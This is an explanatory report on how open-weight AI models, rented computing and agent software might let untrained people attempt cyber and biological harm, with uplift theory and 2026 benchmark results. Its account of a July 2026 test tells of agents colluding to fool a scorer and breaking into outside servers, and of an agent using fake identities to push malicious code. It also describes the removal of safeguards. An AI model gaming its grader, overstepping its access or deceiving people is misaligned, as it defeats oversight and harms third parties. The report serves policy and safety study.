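# Misuse of public AI models and rented computing by people without technical training

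## What is at issue: public models, rented computers and untrained users

Since the early 2020s, companies have offered the public AI models that write prose and computer code, and some publish the model itself as files that anyone can copy. A person can run such a model on a computer rented by the hour and connect it to free software that lets it act on the internet. Some harmful work, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a dangerous pathogen, has until now taken years of training. People working in AI safety and AI policy disagree about how far a downloaded model, a rented computer and ready-made software can replace that training, and about what could slow down someone who tries to use them this way. Most of the evidence concerns computer intrusion, and biology is the other main field.

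### Models, agents and who runs them

A language model consists mainly of numbers, often many billions of them, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training material well. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it takes far less computing than training. This matters for misuse because somebody else has already paid for the training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that hostile states and malicious groups can use open models "without the resources required to design models from scratch".

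A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude send text and receive replies through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the developer can watch what they ask for. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The downloaded copy comes with no such screening. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), in its review of how governments handle these models, stresses that nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Open-weight models range in size from those that need specialised hardware to those that fit on a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight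 Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, who adds that most of the capable ones are now Chinese. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months.

Developers usually add refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Users of an open-weight model can change its weights, the numbers that hold the results of that training, so they can undo it with further training and produce a stripped model, one that no longer refuses. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 US government report, warned that direct access to weights lets individuals strip out safety features. Models that never refuse now circulate for free and are the subject of WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

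Closed models are vulnerable too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. A developer who notices such an attack can fix the weakness and close the account, but cannot restore safeguards that someone has removed from a downloaded copy of a model.

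An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that the agent does so "with little to no human oversight". Scaffolding, the software around the model, turns a program that answers questions into an agent. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to run or a page to open. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the running record and sends the record back to the model, which picks the next step. This loop can repeat thousands of times without a person reading any of it. Scaffolding also stores notes for the model, which by itself retains nothing between calls.

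Users may own the processors they use, rent them by the hour from a cloud company or marketplace (rented compute), or pay an inference provider, a company that runs models, often open-weight ones, for its customers. This choice determines who else could notice misuse.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can see the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer or its partners | The developer | The developer |
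| Open-weight model through an inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider |
| Open-weight model on rented compute | The user | Normally only the user; the computing provider sees an account, a payment and busy processors | The computing provider |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user | Only the user | Nobody |

### What a harmful agent depends on

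An agent that does harm on somebody's behalf needs a capable model that will comply with the request, hardware, tools, a target, and a way to turn access into profit or damage. The attempt fails if any of these is missing, so even a very capable model is not enough on its own.

AI most obviously supplies capability, though how much is disputed. A model stripped of its safeguards will also carry out harmful requests. General-purpose agent software is free, and a model that can write code can make tools it lacks. In computer intrusion, an agent can also search for targets, since any reachable machine with a weakness is one. AI also helps defenders, so a target that was vulnerable last year may not be now. Security researchers told reporters for the WNYC piece that companies using the most advanced closed models to find and patch their own flaws may keep an edge over attackers using open-weight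 models.

Hardware costs money and usually requires an account with a company. To profit from a stolen database, somebody has to find a buyer or extort the owner, then receive the payment without getting caught. A model can draft the messages and give advice, but the money has to go somewhere that a person controls. Biology also involves physical work. A model can explain a laboratory step, but it cannot obtain the material or notice that the culture smells wrong unless somebody has connected it to equipment that can. Much of a computer intrusion, by contrast, takes place entirely on computers, which is one reason to be careful about applying findings about intrusions to biology, or the reverse.

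Someone must also know what to ask for and recognise when the agent has gone wrong. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy organisation Encode AI, imagines that this requirement will disappear. In a post included in Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026), he predicts that criminals will tell an unguarded model to "make me money by any means necessary". That order would leave the choice of target, method and business plan to the model. The person would still have to obtain the model, pay for the processors and collect the proceeds, but none of that takes technical training.

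People who lack the skill to carry out an attack can also buy tools for it. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP, mentions underground marketplaces that sell pre-packaged AI tools, which lower the skill an attack requires. But criminals sold ready-made attack kits long before language models existed, and people could already find dangerous information through search engines. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI than with the other means available. A model that provides a dangerous procedure gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same page in a minute.

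### Harm on request and harm nobody asked for

"Dangerous AI behaviour" has two meanings that public discussion often confuses. In one, a person asks for something harmful and the model does it. In the other, an agent does something harmful that nobody requested, usually while pursuing an ordinary goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers them in separate chapters, with cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Misuse of a downloaded model by an untrained user is malicious use, whereas the most famous AI incident of 2026 was a malfunction.

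In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept them away from the open internet and from one another. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages that all the agents could reach. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

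OpenAI then let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to collect information for the rest. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of its servers and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a computing environment that a stranger had rented from a cloud company, which gave them free use of computing that an outsider would have to pay for.

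The agents' motive is not entirely settled. OpenAI describes them as hunting for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. METR's account of motive deserves less confidence than its head count, because its team had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it found unreliable. Experts also disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. In interviews for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security professor Alan Woodward thought that the agent had done what it was asked and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, answered that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable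 way to do it.

None of this shows what an outsider can do, because specialists at one of the world's leading laboratories set up the test. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It had also allowed some agents far more computation per task than its products offer. A member of the public with a ChatGPT account in July 2026 had no access to a setup like this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and scaffolding could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. Specialist testing has also revealed other alarming conduct. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a test by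 the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented several identities to talk a programmer into accepting malicious code.

Still, the incident bears indirectly on misuse, because it suggests what a model at that level does with its filters off and plenty of computing. OpenAI expects attackers to build such groups of agents on purpose. This forecast assumes that downloadable models will reach the same level and that somebody will pay for hundreds of agents at once. Defense One reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote in August that open models were slightly below the frontier and had not yet shown any propensity to deceive humans. If they catch up, the two meanings may become hard to separate in practice, because a user who gives a vague and greedy order could set off methods he never thought of and could not have described.

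### The untrained individual among other attackers

In this report, a novice is a person without training in the field of the task, so a professional programmer is a novice in virology. Individual studies draw the line in different places. A skilled criminal already knows how to break into systems and gains mostly speed and volume from an agent. A state group has staff, money and patience, and could build or steal much of what it cannot download. An untrained individual could in principle gain the most, because AI would have to replace the skill itself. That dependence also makes the untrained individual the most vulnerable when the agent fails in a way that only an expert would spot.

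It is hard to tell who is behind an attack from the use of public tools alone. In early July 2026 somebody attacked the government of Taiwan with a system built on two open-source agent platforms that anyone could have downloaded. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the system ran up to eight agents in parallel, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The campaign came in twelve waves against 21 connected systems, which does not look like a beginner's work. Experts suspect an operator based in China, though neither Taiwan nor Dream, the company that uncovered the campaign, has confirmed this. Agents may make it harder to tell attackers apart. Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Defense One that investigators recognise attackers partly by their habits,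 and that those habits vanish if everybody's agents use the same tactics. Some novices, the subject of later case reports, became known because somebody caught them.

### Where safeguards can sit

Safeguards can apply to the model, the platforms that distribute or serve it, or the companies that rent out the processors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) sorts the technical options for the model itself by stage, from the choice of training data through training, evaluation and deployment to monitoring after release. For example, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide after testing not to publish the weights. All of these measures must either be taken before release or remain effective whatever the downloader does to the model.

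Platforms include the repositories that host model files, the inference providers and the makers of agent software. They can remove a stripped model, filter requests or refuse a customer. Computing providers can do less about content, because they normally do not see it, but they know who pays. A know-your-customer rule would require them to establish who a customer is before serving them. The argument for looking beyond the model is that most people need these companies to use one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that users have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers of firms like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. It concedes that this may not hold for offshore facilities. Khawam (2026) argues similarly, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of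 Open-Weight Models*, that developers lose control of a model once they publish it and that controls work only at the right chokepoints.

Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers increasingly combine several, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence in depth. The combined measures can also block people with good reasons to ask. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out how the July attackers had got in, the safeguards blocked them, and they used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

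The number of layers a user meets depends heavily on the size of the model. Once someone has downloaded a model that fits on a laptop, neither the platform nor a computing provider can control its use. The largest open-weight models need machines that few individuals own, so an untrained person who wants to use one will usually have to become a customer of a company that provides them.

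## Theory: how a dangerous capability spreads and who gains from it

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so abilities that only a rich company can afford today will eventually come within reach of individuals. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who benefits and in what order. One of their examples is a program that sorts images. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips did more calculations per dollar by then, and better algorithms needed fewer calculations. In simplified notation:

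performance = A(H(investment))

H converts dollars into calculations, and A converts calculations into performance. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chips' calculations per dollar double about every two years, and that the calculations needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or roughly 160-fold in four years, which is close to the actual fall in cost on the image test.

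Cheaper training has two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous ability, "Capability X", appears once a model passes a certain level. The largest developer reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest developer is well past X, especially as the leaders keep raising their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A few companies should therefore encounter each new dangerous ability before anyone else, and they can use stronger models for defence than attackers have.

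The leaders can lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending barely improves them and everyone else catches up. In some fields, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. The prospects are better in computer security, because a stronger model can find a flaw before weaker ones do, and somebody can then repair it.

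In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people use only AI systems they have trained themselves. If training costs fell at the rate seen in image recognition, which may not hold for language models, the cost of a $100 million training run would take about seven years to fall to $10,000. Publishing the weights removes that wait, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge when they drop the assumption later in the paper.

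People who download a model still have to run it, and perhaps alter it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the framework also describes how a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and pass the result to ordinary users, who don't have to modify anything. A novice then needs only the hardware to run the model.

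### The time defenders have to prepare

After a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability, it takes some time for everyone else to get it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, because defenders know what attackers will soon have and can prepare for it. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

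Toner objects that this confuses two kinds of target. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time. Those stay few and expensive, so regulators can find them. The other is a fixed ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. That gets cheaper every year, so regulators have to watch more and more people. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, she writes, inspectors would end up scrutinising anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the related point that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling how AI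 spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that societies should also adapt.

For computer security, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalent models. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, researching vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

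The months by which open-weight models trail the most advanced ones may be too short a buffer for defenders. A software company can write a patch in that time, but nobody can build a vaccine factory. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if progress is very fast. She also raises the possibility that a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer.

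### Has the need for skill kept harm rare?

All this matters more if a lack of skill has been holding people back, as Bruce Schneier argued in July 2026 in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. For most of history, he writes, skill and ability were the same thing, and computers separated them. The hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes were experts, while the "script kiddies" who ran attack programs written by others understood little of what they did. Schneier thinks AI is widening this gap in every field. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone untraceably, yet murderous doctors are rare. He credits their long training, which "also instills a moral and ethical code".

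Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had made a similar argument in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He reasons that a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose. He writes that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", and that AI would break this correlation by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a virologist.

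The argument has four premises:

- Many people wish to do serious harm.
- Few of them are able to.
- The training that makes people able also makes them less willing.
- AI provides the ability without the training.

The number of people who wish to do harm depends on the kind of harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The US has 5 to 8 homicides per 100,000 people a year, and the wish to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers is far rarer. Righetti estimates one to three attempts a year per 100 million people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own side, but some doomsday cults and extreme environmentalists might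 want such an epidemic. Greed is enough to motivate computer crime, so the premise that many people wish to do harm is much safer there.

The premise that few people are able to cause harm has to be about harm on a large scale. One reader replied to Schneier that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way, which is true of killing one person or several. In biology the premise looks sound, since Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could engineer a virus, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. In computer intrusion it covers only attacks that need judgement, because beginners could already launch crude attacks in the 1990s.

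The claim about restraint is the weakest of the four. It depends on trained people having a lower rate of violence than everyone else, and a shortage of famous murderous doctors cannot establish that, because doctors are also rare. Most of the Swiss life scientists consulted for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* thought the risk of misuse very low and pointed out that there had been only one large-scale case, the anthrax letters of 2001. But the likely sender, Bruce Ivins, was a biodefence researcher. Amodei mentions him alongside the Unabomber, who was a mathematician, and concedes in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that many terrorists seem to be "at least relatively well-educated". Audrey Kurth Cronin, in CTC Sentinel (2022), counts "knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives" among the main new sources of biological risk.

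Righetti puts the rate of attempts among biologists with doctorates at about 0.3 per million a year, at least ten times the rate for everyone else. Perhaps people attempt what they think they can do. If so, AI could increase the number of attempts as well as how often they succeed. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for people without doctorates in the scenario where AI helps them.

Some of Schneier's readers proposed a different explanation for the restraint. Long training may filter people rather than improve them, since impulsive people drop out and teachers fail students who seem dangerous. AI would bypass this filter just as it would bypass a moral education, so the conclusion still holds. But if impatience stops people, it will keep doing so as long as the work takes months. Amodei calls a similar argument the best objection to his own view, though too flimsy to rely on. The biosecurity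 experts and forecasters Righetti surveyed guessed that about 35% of would-be epidemic terrorists would keep going for three months and 5% for a year. In a computer intrusion, an AI agent can do most of the prolonged work, so the attacker needs less patience.

Experiments with novices are needed to show whether AI provides ability without training. Schneier goes too far when he writes that small, cheap open models are "just as good as" the frontier ones, since they lag by some months. Earlier forecasts of this kind also suggest caution. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, published in 2014, quotes a 2003 prediction that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and a 2008 prediction that people of average intelligence would create new organisms in their garages. It lists the supposed threat from amateur biologists among the field's "myths". However, those forecasts concerned kits and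 reagents, which, unlike an AI model, cannot be asked what went wrong.

### Counting expected incidents

A simple formula combines these premises. For each group of people, multiply its size by the share who intend harm and by their chance of success, then add up the groups:

expected incidents = sum over groups of (people × share with intent × chance of success)

All the figures in this table are invented, and the period is one year.

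| Group | People | Share with intent | Chance of success | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Novices without AI | 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| Novices with weak AI help | 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Novices with strong AI help | 100 million | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 |

Without AI, nearly all the danger comes from experts, although novices outnumber them ten thousand to one. Making novices ten times as likely to succeed raises the total danger only from 0.051 to 0.06. Making them a thousand times as likely to succeed raises it to 1.05, almost all of it from novices. The two groups are equally dangerous when novices succeed 0.05% of the time. The total is just as sensitive to the number of people and their intent, but the chance of success is the factor that AI could change a thousandfold.

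A measure of relative improvement can therefore mislead. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as a person's performance with AI divided by their performance with ordinary tools. Both AI rows in the table show large uplift, tenfold and a thousandfold, but only one is alarming. If the person never succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably treat as a warning flag. But the ratio would be infinite even if the success rate with AI were only one in a million. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The effect on the number of attacks depends on how likely success was without the models.

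A thousandfold jump is possible because difficult work has many steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps, and that an expert has a 90% chance of completing each one and a novice has a 30% chance. The expert finishes the project 35% of the time and the novice 0.0006% of the time. If AI reliably completes seven of the steps, the expert's chance doubles to 73%, while the novice's rises more than four-thousandfold, to 2.7%. If the novice cannot do one of the remaining steps at all, their chance is still zero.

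Righetti applies a longer version of the formula to real groups of people: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million graduates in science and engineering, and 200 million others. It adds factors for avoiding detection and for whether an outbreak spreads. In the scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of the graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Multiplying Righetti's rounded inputs gives the same shift as in the invented example, with the biologists' share of the risk falling from about 70% to less than a fifth. The ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before AI's help and 0.15% to 13% after, and the estimates depend heavily on judgements about intent that nobody can check. Eleven outside reviewers estimated a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1%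 to 0.6%.

For intrusion, the formula also needs the number of attempts each attacker makes. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* separates this from the number of attackers, since AI could increase either. An AI agent can try thousands of targets, whereas a person building a virus may get one or two tries.

The expected number of incidents also does not show how they cluster. Another of Schneier's readers argued that a vast increase in unskilled attackers would not matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This argument has some merit if they all use the same model. In the example with strong AI help, 100 novices try and each has a 1% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 63%. If they all succeed or fail together, there is a 99% chance of no incidents and a 1% chance of 100 at once. The expected number is 1 in both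 cases, but the second could look safe for years.

### Marginal risk

Even a correct count of incidents would not show how many were due to open-weight models. To work that out, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the idea of marginal risk, the risk to society that these models add beyond what people could do without them. A novice without an open-weight model still has search engines, criminal tools for sale and closed models. If these already gave the novices in the table a success rate of 0.5%, an open-weight model that raised it to 1% would add half an incident a year. The same model would seem to add a whole incident a year if the comparison were with novices who had no help.

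Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then to show what risk open models add, how easily new defences could counter it, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They applied this test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They argue that some of the disagreement about open models arose because researchers had examined different parts of the problem. The existing risk is also disputed. Amodei, responding to the objection that dangerous biological information is already online, says search engines never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how.

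They also worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models run on an ordinary laptop and let non-experts produce images of specific people. They found little marginal risk for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems.

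The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026 Schneier was describing models that could break into networks with little direction, so the conclusion needs to be reassessed, but the same method can still be used. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only known kinds of risk and does not weigh them against the benefits of openness.

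Choosing a baseline also becomes harder as models accumulate. Tse and colleagues point out that if analysts compare each new open-weight model with those already available, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest release.

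## Tests of what downloadable models can do

A novice's gain from a downloaded model depends first on how much of the work the model can do by itself. Government institutes, companies and research groups measured this many times during 2026, nearly always for computer intrusion. They gave a model a task and some tools, let it work alone, and recorded how far it got. Specialists prepared the task and connected the tools, and no novice took part, so an untrained person may get less out of the same model than the testers did.

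### Three kinds of test

The simplest tests are sets of narrow tasks that each measure one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, gives results on 70 such tasks. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 need one to three years of experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Even the easiest tasks therefore require more knowledge than an untrained person has. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge by the token.

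Testers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to check whether a model can combine many skills. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The exercise starts with the attacker already inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to break in. It is also easier than attacking a well-defended company because nobody is watching for intruders, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers have made sure that the attack can be completed.

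The third design tests how well a model writes exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains the scoring. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that repairs the flaw, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI then counts how many of 16 achievements the model has reached, ranging from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. A model can earn a fair share of the points without gaining control of the target.

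None of these tests covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. CAISI did ask several models, including open-weight ones, sensitive biological questions. It recorded whether they answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Neither "The Last Ones" nor ExploitBench measures whether an agent can copy itself to another machine and keep working there. To do that, an agent would need to break into a machine that has room for its weights and processors able to run them.

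### Results up to July 2026

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models that it considered candidates for the lead in this field: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

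Both did less well on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the leading models even then. AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. This matters for misuse because better scaffolding might fix the second problem but probably not the first. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the narrow tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks.

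The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on the range at about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

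AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker's budget is in dollars, and $85 pays for about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. A token limit also understates what a model can do if it is still making progress when the tokens run out. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. But extra runs help only if a model sometimes gets past the obstacle that stops it. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, and the cause looks more like an obstacle it could not pass than a shortage of tokens.

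CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and judged the model about as capable at intrusion as Opus 4.6. It also compared GLM-5.2 with newer closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected defenders. CTF-Archive, in the last column, is a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a security training platform.

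| Model | ExploitBench, share of points | CTF-Archive, share solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For this comparison, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as request filters, but ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. The table therefore ranks the models by ability, and an attacker without special access might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger model that blocks the request.

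AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in July, just before its Chinese maker, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between rounds of testing means little. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial successes. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading US models did so for 20 on average.

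Kimi K3 came closer to the leaders on the simulated network, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, the two most reliable in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has directed it to do so and given it initial access.

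One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each run had an independent 10% chance, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, with only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. A real company might also notice the first failed attempt and fix the vulnerability, which the simulated company never does.

### GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI wrote in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and delayed publishing the weights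 by two weeks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

A developer's own scores may overstate what its model can do. Z.ai placed its previous model, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote. A model's training data may include questions from public tests, which can raise its score without making it more useful on new problems.

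Outside testers nevertheless agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could, and that it came without meaningful safeguards. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarised the findings as showing that GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous.

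Government testers have no such interest. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that CAISI's tests confirmed Anthropic's findings. It also reports that a lighter version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. That figure is a weak basis for estimating costs, because AI agents wrote the article from another outlet's report and no person read it before publication.

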